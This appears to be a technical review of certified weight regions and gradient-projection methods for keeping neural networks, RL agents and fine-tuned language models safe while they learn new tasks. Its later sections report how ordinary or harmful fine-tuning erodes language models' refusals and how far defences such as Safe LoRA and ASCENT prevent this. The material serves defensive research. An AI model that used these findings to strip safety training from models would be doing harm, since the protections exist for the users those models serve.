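The requirement concerns the average over all inputs of a task, but the check uses only N examples. As in the earlier tests of single policies, Hoeffding's inequality gives the allowance needed for sampling error. For a score between 0 and 1, with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.039, so a box needs a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample to guarantee 90% over all inputs. In the version that keeps old data, the learner computes each new box from 200 examples per task, for which the allowance would be 0.087.

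One successful test of the box covers every later update that stays inside it, including updates that depend on earlier results, because the interval bound covers the worst θ in the box for every example. A learner that instead tests 1,000 updates separately has to divide its permitted error among them.

However, the inequality assumes that the box doesn't depend on the sample. The optimiser adjusts both ends of each weight's interval until the sample passes, so it tends to widen the box wherever those examples tolerate it, though other examples may not. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a box computed from a single test point could be much larger and guarantee almost nothing. Their text describes an evaluation set held out from training, but their algorithm computes each box from the same data that trained the model. Even data held out from training would not satisfy the assumption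 if they had been used to fit the box. A certificate obtained this way is valid for the examples in the sample, but the allowance of 0.039 does not extend it to new ones.

The remedy is to fit the box on one set of examples and test it on another. The algorithm also saves many boxes during the optimisation, up to about 100 in the CIFAR-10 settings, and certifies each one. Making all 100 certificates hold together with 95% confidence would raise the allowance for sampling error on 1,000 fresh examples only from 0.039 to 0.062.

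Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker deal with a related problem without a second dataset. They certify a bound on how much changing one example can affect a trained model's loss, but this bound might be unusually low for the dataset they have. They therefore also consider datasets that differ from it in k of its n examples, multiply each dataset's bound by e^(−k/√n), and take the largest result. With 95% confidence, the average gap between performance on training data and on new data is at most about 3.9 times this value. A similar argument might work for fitted boxes, but they apply it only to trained models.

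### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran Split-MNIST, the five-task digit test, 100 times. Their network had two convolutional layers and a dense layer, all trainable. In the class-incremental setting, its accuracy was competitive with that of methods without guarantees. In the domain-incremental setting, its average accuracy was similar to that of those methods, and it retained more accuracy on the first task. InterContiNet's boxes often shrank to almost nothing. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

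The experiment on photographs (Split-CIFAR10) used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights. The whole network was trained on the first task, but later updates changed only the last layer, so the certificates cover only changes to that layer. The results were again competitive. In the domain-incremental setting, the method was more accurate than the others, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below the accuracy the other methods achieved.

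The language tests covered even less of the model. Five frozen language models turned each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. A single linear layer learned to detect hate speech from the embeddings of one dataset. The researchers computed a safe box for this layer, then trained it on five other hate-speech datasets. In a second test, they started with a classifier that labeled English texts as positive, neutral or negative, and updated it for other languages.

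In both tests, the certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task. Performance on the new data sometimes fell slightly and sometimes matched or exceeded a baseline without a certificate. But the hate-speech baseline always used M2-BERT embeddings. When a classifier built on a different embedding model matches it, better embeddings may be the reason, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the box reduced performance.

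### Large boxes that are not useful

The optimiser can make a box larger without making it more useful. Suppose the scalar controller's gain is k + 0.001m, with k = 1.2 and m = 0 at the start. If size is measured as the sum of the widths, the largest safe box lets m range from −900 to 900 and keeps k fixed. The learner could still reach every safe gain by changing m, but a gradient step moves the gain a million times less through m than through k, so it would hardly learn anything.

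Similarly, on Split-MNIST the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came early. Later boxes seem to have gained their size from weights that barely affect the output, while the important weights had almost no room to change. The algorithm therefore saves boxes along the way, and during training it can clip the weights to whichever saved box is nearest or gives the lowest loss on the current data.

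A more direct remedy is to tell the optimiser which weights need room. If a small sample of the next task is available, the learner can estimate which weights matter for it, freeze the others, and enlarge the box only in the directions that remain. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call this sample a look-ahead buffer. They tested it on two class-incremental digit tasks, with 15 runs per setting:

| How the learner chose the box | Accuracy on the second task |
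|---|---|
| Largest box, no weights frozen | 0.20 |
| Weights important to the old task frozen, best setting | 0.39 |
| Weights unimportant to the next task frozen (82.5% of them) | 0.73 |

Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 even in the last row. The result also depended on the share of frozen weights, and at 95% accuracy fell to 0.07 or less, probably because too few weights were left to learn with. A look-ahead buffer doesn't weaken the guarantee for the old task, because the box still has to pass the same check. If the next task differs from the sample, the box is still safe but may not allow the changes the learner needs to make.

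### Why early layers barely move

Interval bounds loosen with depth, which also limits certified regions. In the example with single neurons, the output range of 1.7 to 2.3 after one layer would become 0.66 to 5.42 after ten. These limits are exact for a chain of single neurons, though the output reaches them only when every weight is at an extreme value at once. A real layer sums hundreds of terms, and the interval method also ignores the dependence between terms that share values, so the excess over the true range grows with both depth and width.

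A change to an early weight passes through every later layer and widens all the ranges after it, whereas a change to the last layer affects only the output. The optimiser can therefore allow wide ranges in the last layers but only narrow ones in the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in deep enough networks the early layers will be effectively frozen. Their method can in principle be applied to a network of any size, but their tests on large models allowed only a final layer to change. In the language tests, certified updates could change how a classifier labelled a model's embeddings, but not the text the model would generate.

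## Do certified regions work for reinforcement learning agents?

The boxes in the last section guarantee a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of examples, and retraining a classifier doesn't change which images people show it. But a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so updating its policy also changes which states it visits. A certificate computed from the old policy's data may not cover the new states.

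Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which data from a safe policy lead to a controller that always fails. The state x must stay at or above zero. The designer's model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the control moves x in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. The old policy always applies u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. When x starts between 0 and 1 and runs last two seconds, the model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs. The designer then builds a barrier filter that allows for errors of up to 1.34 by applying a large positive u. This would raise x in the model but lowers it in the true system, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.63 seconds. The new controller's larger inputs make the model's error about twice the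 bound from the start.

Their remedy is to collect new data after each policy change and to add an allowance for how much the next change could raise the error. The constant in this allowance grows exponentially with the length of a run.

### Covering every state instead of the visited ones

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker avoid the problem by certifying the policy in every state where it could act unsafely, even states it never visits. Their agent has learned one task safely and must learn another without becoming unsafe on the first.

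One of their test environments is Frozen Lake, a grid that the agent has to cross without stepping into a hole. The designer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. Here, that means any move into a hole. The algorithm lists every state with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions available there. It then finds a box of parameters around the old policy in which every policy acts safely in all the listed states. To find the box, it uses interval bound propagation and the region-finding algorithm of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues.

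The optimiser maximises the volume of the box, not the sum of its widths, which helps with a problem from the last section. When the gain was k + 0.001m, the safe box with the largest total width did not allow k to change. The box with the largest volume allows k to change by 0.45 and m by 450 in either direction, so the agent can still learn by changing k.

The agent then learns the new task with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. After each update, it clips every weight to the box. Because the list contains every relevant state, the certificate needs no allowance for sampling error.

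The old policy must already be safe in every listed state, including those it never reaches, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Anisimov and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on the list before computing the box.

### The threshold for a safe action

The guarantee concerns the *greedy* action, the one to which the policy gives the highest probability. Like accuracy, it changes in jumps, so the optimiser works with p, the total probability of all the safe actions in a state. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. The greedy action is safe in every listed state if, in each of them,

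p > M/(1 + M)

At most M safe actions share a total probability of p, so the most likely of them has a probability of at least p/M, which is more than 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions share the remaining 1 − p, which is less than 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most likely action overall.

In Frozen Lake the agent has four moves, and next to a single hole three of them are safe. With M = 3, the threshold is 3/4. If the safe moves have a total probability of 0.76, the unsafe move has a probability of 0.24 and the most likely safe move has at least 0.253.

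A total below the threshold is inconclusive. These two policies both have a total of 0.74:

| | Safe moves | Unsafe move | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.40, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.26 | Safe |
| Second policy | 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.26 | Unsafe |

(One of the paper's propositions treats any total at or below the threshold as proof that the policy is unsafe, apparently by mistake, since the appendix gives counterexamples.)

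Sharpening the probabilities can settle some of these cases. Squaring each probability and rescaling them to add up to 1 keeps their order, so the greedy action stays the same. The first policy's total rises to 0.76, which passes, while the second's falls to 0.73.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Anisimov and colleagues compare their method with unconstrained PPO and with *elastic weight consolidation*, a common defence against catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as a penalty on the loss L_B of the new task:

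L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ, its *Fisher information*, measures how strongly the weight affects the network's output probabilities on that task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter more.

A new task can overcome the penalty on changing old parameters if its gradient is large enough. Suppose the scalar controller's old gain is 1.2 and λF = 1. A new task that pushes the gain upward with a constant slope of 0.3 moves it to 1.5, which is safe. A slope of 1 moves it to 2.2, which exceeds the safe limit of 2.1. Clipping would have stopped the gain at that limit.

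The penalty also preserves the old policy's unsafe behavior. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested it on simulated robots that lose and regain legs and have to stay under a speed limit. On a two-legged runner, adding the penalty to PPO lowered the safety cost only from 7,368 to 6,423, while three safe reinforcement learning methods kept it below 850. On a four-legged robot, adding the penalty raised the cost from 9,181 to 11,062. Subtracting five times the cost from the reward brought the cost down to 393 on the runner and 312 on the four-legged robot. But on a third benchmark, where a robot arm had to work without tipping over a coffee mug, the same change to the reward cut the success rate from 88% to 14%.

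Combining the penalty with a safe learning algorithm may work better. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes robot experiments in which such a combination reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control, though only under the conditions tested.

### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested the updated policies on the old task. In Frozen Lake, the two tasks have holes in different places.

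| Frozen Lake layout | Safe episodes, unconstrained | Safe episodes, elastic weight consolidation | Safe episodes, SafeAdapt | Old goal reached, SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4×4 | 10% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Diagonal 4×4 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Diagonal 6×6 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Diagonal 8×8 | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |

Every method solved the new task in every run, except SafeAdapt on the 8×8 grid, where it succeeded in 88% of runs. The averages and standard deviations for that grid fit eight runs, not ten, so the shortfall is probably a single failure, which is too little to show whether the box had become too tight. All the percentages come from a few runs, but SafeAdapt's perfect safety record doesn't depend on them because the proof predicts it.

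On the standard grid, the unconstrained policies still acted safely in 88% of the listed states, but only one run in ten was safe. The share of safe states can be a misleading measure of forgetting because a single bad move on the route the agent takes can end an episode in a hole.

The reverse happened in the second environment, Poisoned Apple, where the agent collects good apples on a 5×5 grid and has to avoid poisoned ones. After learning the new task, all three methods had 100% safe episodes on the old one. The unconstrained policies and those with the penalty were unsafe in 7% of the listed states on average, but their routes didn't pass through those states. SafeAdapt's advantage was therefore limited to states that the other agents didn't visit.

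The box didn't preserve performance in Poisoned Apple either. Reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with both SafeAdapt and unconstrained training, and to 1.02 with elastic weight consolidation. On the new task, SafeAdapt and unconstrained training both earned 0.96, and elastic weight consolidation earned 0.86.

Two features of the tests probably favoured SafeAdapt. Elastic weight consolidation used one penalty strength, λ = 5,000, in both environments, and a stronger penalty might have kept more runs safe. The network's input also usually identifies the task, through a task label in Frozen Lake and the positions of the apples in Poisoned Apple, so the old safety rules and the new goal rarely require different actions on the same input. If the input did not distinguish the tasks and the best new route crossed a cell that used to be a hole, no policy in the certified region could take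 that route.

### What the certificate leaves out

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions. The designer can write the labels as a short rule, such as "don't move into a hole", but the algorithm still has to go through every state. This is easy for a 64-cell grid but impossible for a robot that sees through a camera.

If an environment has few enough states to list, an action filter could also look up each state and block the unsafe moves. This would have made all the policies in the table safe on the old task. SafeAdapt's advantage is that the policy stays safe without the filter.

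The labels account for only the next step. In Frozen Lake this is enough for safety over a whole episode, because the proof assumes that every listed state has a safe action, so the agent can always avoid the next hole. The assumption fails for the car that can't brake in time, because some later state has no safe action. The designer would have to label as unsafe every action that leads to such a state, then every action that leads to a state with only unsafe actions, and so on. This amounts to computing the viable set, which requires a model of the dynamics. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from an existing action filter, which could take several steps into account.

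The guarantee also covers only greedy actions on the old task, whereas PPO explores by sampling actions from its policy. With M = 3 and no sharpening, a certified policy can still give an unsafe move a probability of almost 25% in each listed state. An agent that passes through ten such states in each episode could therefore make at least one unsafe move in up to 94% of episodes.

SafeAdapt gives no safety guarantee on the new task. The agent can fall into any number of new holes while it learns where they are, and the finished policy may still be unsafe on that task. SafeAdapt therefore suits an agent that trains in a simulator and must stay safe on its old task, but it doesn't make learning on a real machine safe.

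### Limiting the ratio between two policies

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, avoid listing states by limiting how far the new policy's action probabilities can rise above those of a safe base policy:

π_new(a|s) ≤ α π_base(a|s) for every action a and state s

Running the base policy many times gives an upper bound ε on its probability of failure. If an episode has at most T steps, the new policy's probability of failure is at most εα^T.

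The bound holds because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, and each choice is at most α times as likely under the new one. A path of T steps is therefore at most α^T times as likely under the new policy, and summing over all unsafe paths shows that the probability of failure is also at most α^T times as high. The bound applies to random actions and continuous states, and the only labels it needs are which finished runs failed.

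The exponent makes the bound weak for long episodes. In Cloete and colleagues' experiment, ε was 0.009. Keeping the bound at 10% then allows:

| Maximum steps T | Largest α | An action with a 50% chance can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.024 | 51.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 50.1% |

The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that at every step all the choices that lead to failure could become α times as likely without any other choice becoming less likely. This can't happen, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, and the resulting overestimate multiplies from step to step.

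In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues had cut the robot's decisions per second tenfold to keep T low. The theoretical bound on the failure rate reached 100% at an α of about 1.25, while an upper bound calculated from 1,000 test runs stayed near 2.5%. For policies trained under the limit, the test-based bound was still about 2.5% at α = 100. At α = 1.12, where the theory guarantees a failure rate of at most 10%, the robot reached its goal only 2.1% faster than with the base policy. At α = 100 it was 14.3% faster, but the theory gave no useful guarantee.

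Unlike SafeAdapt, SPoRt can protect the agent while it explores. But it does this by correcting the policy's action probabilities at every step. As with an action filter, the network may be unsafe without the correction.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the same ratio but chooses the cap from data instead of from a worst-case product. It estimates the risk at each possible cap from earlier runs, reweighted to account for the change in policy, and goes back to the safe policy if no looser cap passes.

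## Do gradient projections keep fine-tuned language models safe?

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained language model on their own data, and the fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests that the original refused, even if the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it answered none of their harmful test requests. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instruction examples, it answered between 60% and 86% of them, depending on the amount of safety training. Certified regions can't yet prevent this, because for language models they cover only a classifier that reads the model's embeddings. Most work on this problem instead uses *gradient projection*, which removes the part of an update that would damage safety. It works with billions of weights, but its guarantees are much weaker than those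 of certified regions.

### Projections against forgetting

The idea comes from research on catastrophic forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store some examples from every old task. At each update they compute the gradient g of the new task's loss and the gradient gₖ of the loss on the stored examples of each old task k. They then replace g with the nearest vector g̃ that satisfies

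g̃ᵀgₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

Since θ moves in the direction −g̃, no old loss rises, to first order.

This is the quadratic program of the safe gradient flow with α = 0. Let hₖ be the loss on task k at the end of training on that task, minus its current loss. Moving along −g̃ changes hₖ at the rate g̃ᵀgₖ, so the condition is dhₖ/dt ≥ 0, whereas the usual barrier condition lets hₖ fall at a rate of up to αhₖ. The learner therefore can't let the loss on an old task rise, even when it is below its limit. If an error pushes an old loss above its limit, the condition forbids a further rise but doesn't require the loss to come back down.

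Suppose there are two parameters, now at (1, 1), and the old loss is half the sum of their squares. The old loss is then 1 and its gradient g₁ is (1, 1). If the new task's gradient is (1, −3), then gᵀg₁ = −2, so an ordinary step would raise the old loss. The projection gives

g̃ = g − (gᵀg₁/‖g₁‖²)g₁ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2)

With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary step ends at (0.9, 1.3), where the old loss is 1.25. The projected step ends at (0.8, 1.2), where the old loss is 1.04, and makes 80% of the ordinary step's first-order progress on the new task. The old loss still rises by 0.04 because of curvature, as with the tangent step on the disc.

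Lopez-Paz and Ranzato solve an equivalent problem with one unknown per old task, so its size doesn't depend on the number of weights. *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (Zhou and Li, 2021) corrects the derivation. On 20 tasks with rotated handwritten digits, the method reached an average accuracy of 86% after one pass through each task's data, compared with 53% for ordinary training. Training on later tasks also raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 percentage points. With five passes per task, the average rose to 89%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2 points. A-GEM, a version that needs less computation, constrains only the average loss on old tasks (summarised in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, 2019). The formula above then gives the answer directly, but one old task can get worse if others improve.

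Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect the network's outputs instead of its losses. For each stored example, they save the gradient of the correct class's score, and they remove the components of each new gradient that lie along the saved ones. Loss gradients almost vanish on examples the network already fits well, so they reveal little about what to protect. Output gradients avoid this problem, but the saved ones become inaccurate as the weights change, and the method performed worse with large learning rates. After training on five tasks with differently scrambled digits, accuracy on the first task was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 85.5% for A-GEM. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that the method resists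 forgetting in an idealised setting where, unlike in real networks, the output gradients stay constant during training.

### Adapting the idea to language models

Storing the gradients is a problem, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) also notes. For a model with 7 billion weights, 200 saved gradients would take 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per number. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) avoids this by using the structure of a linear layer. For one example, the gradient of the layer's weights is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. The method therefore needs to store only a description of the inputs. An update ΔW with ΔWx = 0 for every stored x leaves the layer's output on those inputs unchanged. Such updates make up the *null space* of the inputs.

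*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which introduces a method called GuardSpace, applies this to inputs from harmful prompts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a similar projection once, on the original model, and applies it to every update. (The reverse is also possible: *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) protects general abilities during safety training.)

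An exact null-space projection guarantees invariance for steps of any size. If training projects the updates to every layer it changes, the first layer's outputs on the stored text stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the model's predictions. But the guarantee covers only the stored text. The projection also leaves little room for learning, because a layer with 4,096 inputs has no null space left once the stored text produces 4,096 linearly independent input vectors. A practical method then has to treat rarely used directions as unused, which makes the guarantee approximate.

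Other methods work without stored inputs. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The method subtracts the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference V as the direction of alignment. After fine-tuning, it projects the correction onto V's directions in the layers where the correction differs most from them. In the paper's tests, using the matrix VVᵀ/‖V‖ often worked better than an exact projection. This matrix also rescales the correction, so some of the benefit may come from weakening the fine-tuning.

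*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the formula from the two-parameter example and adds a small step that improves safety. *SPARD* (2026) corrects an update only if the safety loss exceeds a threshold τ. It then moves θ along the safety gradient until a linear estimate of the loss equals τ. This applies the discrete barrier condition with γ = 1 to the linear estimate, so the learner can use its whole margin and is pulled back after an error. In the example, with τ = 1, the ordinary step leaves the old loss at 1.25, and SPARD's correction would reduce it to 1.0125.

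### How much safety the projections preserve

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 explicitly harmful examples. With Safe LoRA, the model's answers to harmful requests scored 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and its general quality scored 6.34 out of 10. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses Safe LoRA as its test case and argues that safety scores after fine-tuning should be judged against what the model can do.

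*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for several methods. These include Safe LoRA and GuardSpace, as well as SaLoRA, which adds safety constraints to low-rank adaptation, and SPA, which protects safety-critical weights. The table averages the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B over four tasks: summarising dialogues, classifying news, solving maths problems and answering science questions.

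| Method | Harmful requests answered | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.8% | 70.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.2% | 80.3 |
| SaLoRA | 30.3% | 79.4 |
| SPA | 29.3% | 79.7 |
| GuardSpace | 28.9% | 79.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 28.6% | 79.0 |
| ASCENT | 7.8% | 81.2 |

The four older methods kept most of the gain in task performance but prevented only about a quarter to a half of the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues ran these comparisons to promote their own method, so they may not have used the best settings for the older ones.

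ASCENT did far better, but it also trains the model to be safer. A second model scores answers to harmful prompts, and ASCENT estimates the gradient of this safety score. Every 16 steps, it moves the weights along the strongest components of this gradient. Between these corrections, it shrinks but does not remove the parts of each task update that would lower the score. The corrections alone accounted for 13.4 of the 24.4 percentage points by which ASCENT improved on ordinary fine-tuning. They also reduced task scores, and the modified task updates brought those scores back up.

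### The basin around a safe model

Projection may be unnecessary if an aligned model stays safe across a large enough region around its weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed the weights of four open chat models in random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. Small changes left safety intact, but beyond a certain distance it collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a *safety basin* and find that a fine-tuned model stays safe as long as it remains inside. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines the basin as the connected part of the safe parameter set that contains the original parameters.

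Measuring the basin along random directions makes it look wider than it is in the directions that matter for safety. Suppose that safety depends strongly on 100 directions in a model with 7 billion weights. A random change has only about 0.012% of its length in those directions, so even a large one barely moves the model along them. *AsFT* (2025) finds that the basin is wide along the direction of alignment training and much narrower along harmful directions. The evidence that a basin exists is good, but its measured width can't be used as a safe distance for fine-tuning.

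Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved towards those of models trained on harmful data. The weights moved quickly at first, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed while the score fell below 1, as one would expect if the model were crossing the edge of a basin.

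### The argument from curvature

If safety depends on few directions, an unrelated task's gradient should be almost orthogonal to them, and fine-tuning should do little harm. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why it often does harm anyway. They measure alignment by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. If the original model is optimal by this measure, a small change Δθ reduces alignment by about

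½ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the full matrix version of the Fisher information used in elastic weight consolidation. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions, and P projects onto them. Springer and colleagues assume three conditions:

1. Almost all of F's total curvature lies in a few directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
2. The fine-tuning gradient g is almost orthogonal to these directions at the start, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for a small ε.
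3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them. If H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, then ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the parameters change by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

Under the second condition, −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The displacement in those directions grows with t². The loss of alignment depends on the square of that displacement, so it grows as γ²t⁴/8.

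Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. Its alignment loss is 50y², regardless of x, and its fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss starts at (−1, 0), so training initially changes only x. As x grows, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, and y grows as roughly 0.05t², where t is the training time. The alignment loss is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. It grows 16-fold each time the training time doubles, so a model could look stable for some time and then fail quickly.

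Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and other first-order defences protect a model only at the start of fine-tuning.

### Projecting at every step

This conclusion does not follow for a method that projects every update. The theorem describes an uncorrected path that merely starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions. With a fixed P, the corrected update is

θ⁺ = θ − η(I − P)g(θ)

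The projection also removes whatever curvature adds to later gradients, so the displacement in the sensitive directions stays at exactly zero, however many steps the learner takes. In the example, y never moves and the alignment cost stays at zero. Springer and colleagues add that a projection could work if it tracked the sensitive directions as they change. But if those directions stayed fixed, a fixed projection would be enough, whatever the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

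Harm must then come from somewhere else, possibly from the directions that P leaves free. A direction with 1% of the largest eigenvalue does as much harm as the most sensitive one if training moves ten times as far along it. Guo and colleagues found that the five strongest directions held 66% of the safety curvature among the top 64, so removing only those five would leave about a third of it. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) argues that safety overlaps heavily with general learning instead of having a separate linear subspace. If so, a projection that removes all the safety directions also removes much of what the model needs to learn.

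The sensitive directions can also rotate as θ changes. Suppose the alignment loss in the example is 50(y − 0.05x²)². At the start, only y matters, as before. But a learner that keeps y at zero now has a loss of 0.125x⁴, which again grows with the fourth power, this time because the safe region is curved. A learner that recomputes the sensitive direction at every step can follow the curve. With steps of 0.1, its loss at x = 1 is about 1% of the loss with a fixed projection.

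The same example shows that the three conditions don't make harm inevitable. Without any projection, x is about t and y is about 0.05t², so training happens to follow the safe curve, and the harm at t = 1 is less than a millionth. The proof doesn't rule this out because its lower bound leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. An appendix on rotating directions requires γ to exceed a constant that depends on the rotation. This requirement excludes the example, but the appendix keeps the same error term. The fourth-power law is therefore a plausible mechanism, but it has not yet been proved to be a minimum rate of harm.

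### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both by changing all the weights and with LoRA. Another model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. The table shows five of the datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
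| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions chosen for their risk | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Two of the LLaMA runs with LoRA ended with a harmfulness of 1.10, just below the original model's 1.11, although the paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made Qwen3 much less safe but had no measurable effect on LLaMA with LoRA, so the amount of harm depends heavily on the model.

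One experiment tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions by estimating F for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, with the gradients compressed to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell steeply, but an estimate from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration is automatic. Guo and colleagues' comparison of safety with science questions, using 100 examples of each, is better evidence. The strongest direction held 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for the science questions.

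The other experiment computed an *overlap score*, essentially ΔθᵀFΔθ for the finished update. When all the weights could change, the score separated most of the risky datasets from the harmless ones. It missed the 100 instructions chosen for their risk, although fine-tuning on them did a lot of harm. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original F a poor guide, and that predicting LoRA's effects may require the second-order term.

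These experiments address concentration and overlap. They don't measure how harm grows during training, estimate γ, or include a run with projected updates, so they don't test the fourth-power rate or the claim that projections fail. Wang and colleagues found that movement towards harmful models was fastest at the start, which doesn't fit a drift that grows with t². But they tracked different directions, which needn't be orthogonal to the first gradient.

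### Following the sensitive directions

Later evidence suggests that sensitivity changes during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had reduced the largest Fisher eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for fine-tuning on science questions. A projection based on the original model would underestimate how sensitive that layer becomes.

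They also fine-tuned a model on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and it still answered 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. Avoiding conflict at the start of fine-tuning helps but is not enough, as Springer and colleagues would expect. Guo and colleagues instead think the model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer produce a refusal in response. Replacing the last layer's activation with the one from the safe model restored 97% of its preference for refusing.

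Some methods now update their projections. *SafeAnchor* (2026) recomputes the safety directions after the model has adapted to each new domain. Qi and colleagues recompute them during training. They compared the main safety directions before and after 16 steps and found a similarity above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of model and task, where 1 means no change, though this still allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. The models answered an average of 5.5% of harmful requests with updates every 4 steps, compared with 11.7% with updates every 24 steps. This fits the idea that old directions go out of date, but each update also includes a step that makes the model safer, so more frequent updates mean more safety training. A fair test would vary how often the method recomputes the directions while keeping the amount of safety training the same.

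None of these methods limits the second-order term Hg directly, and Springer and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to calculate for now. Guo and colleagues used curvature in a simpler way, with a training method that steers the model toward flat regions of the loss. On the Llama model with the most safety training, this reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered after training on 100 examples from 60% to 42%. LoRA reduced it to 11%, but the share with LoRA was 31% after 5,000 examples.

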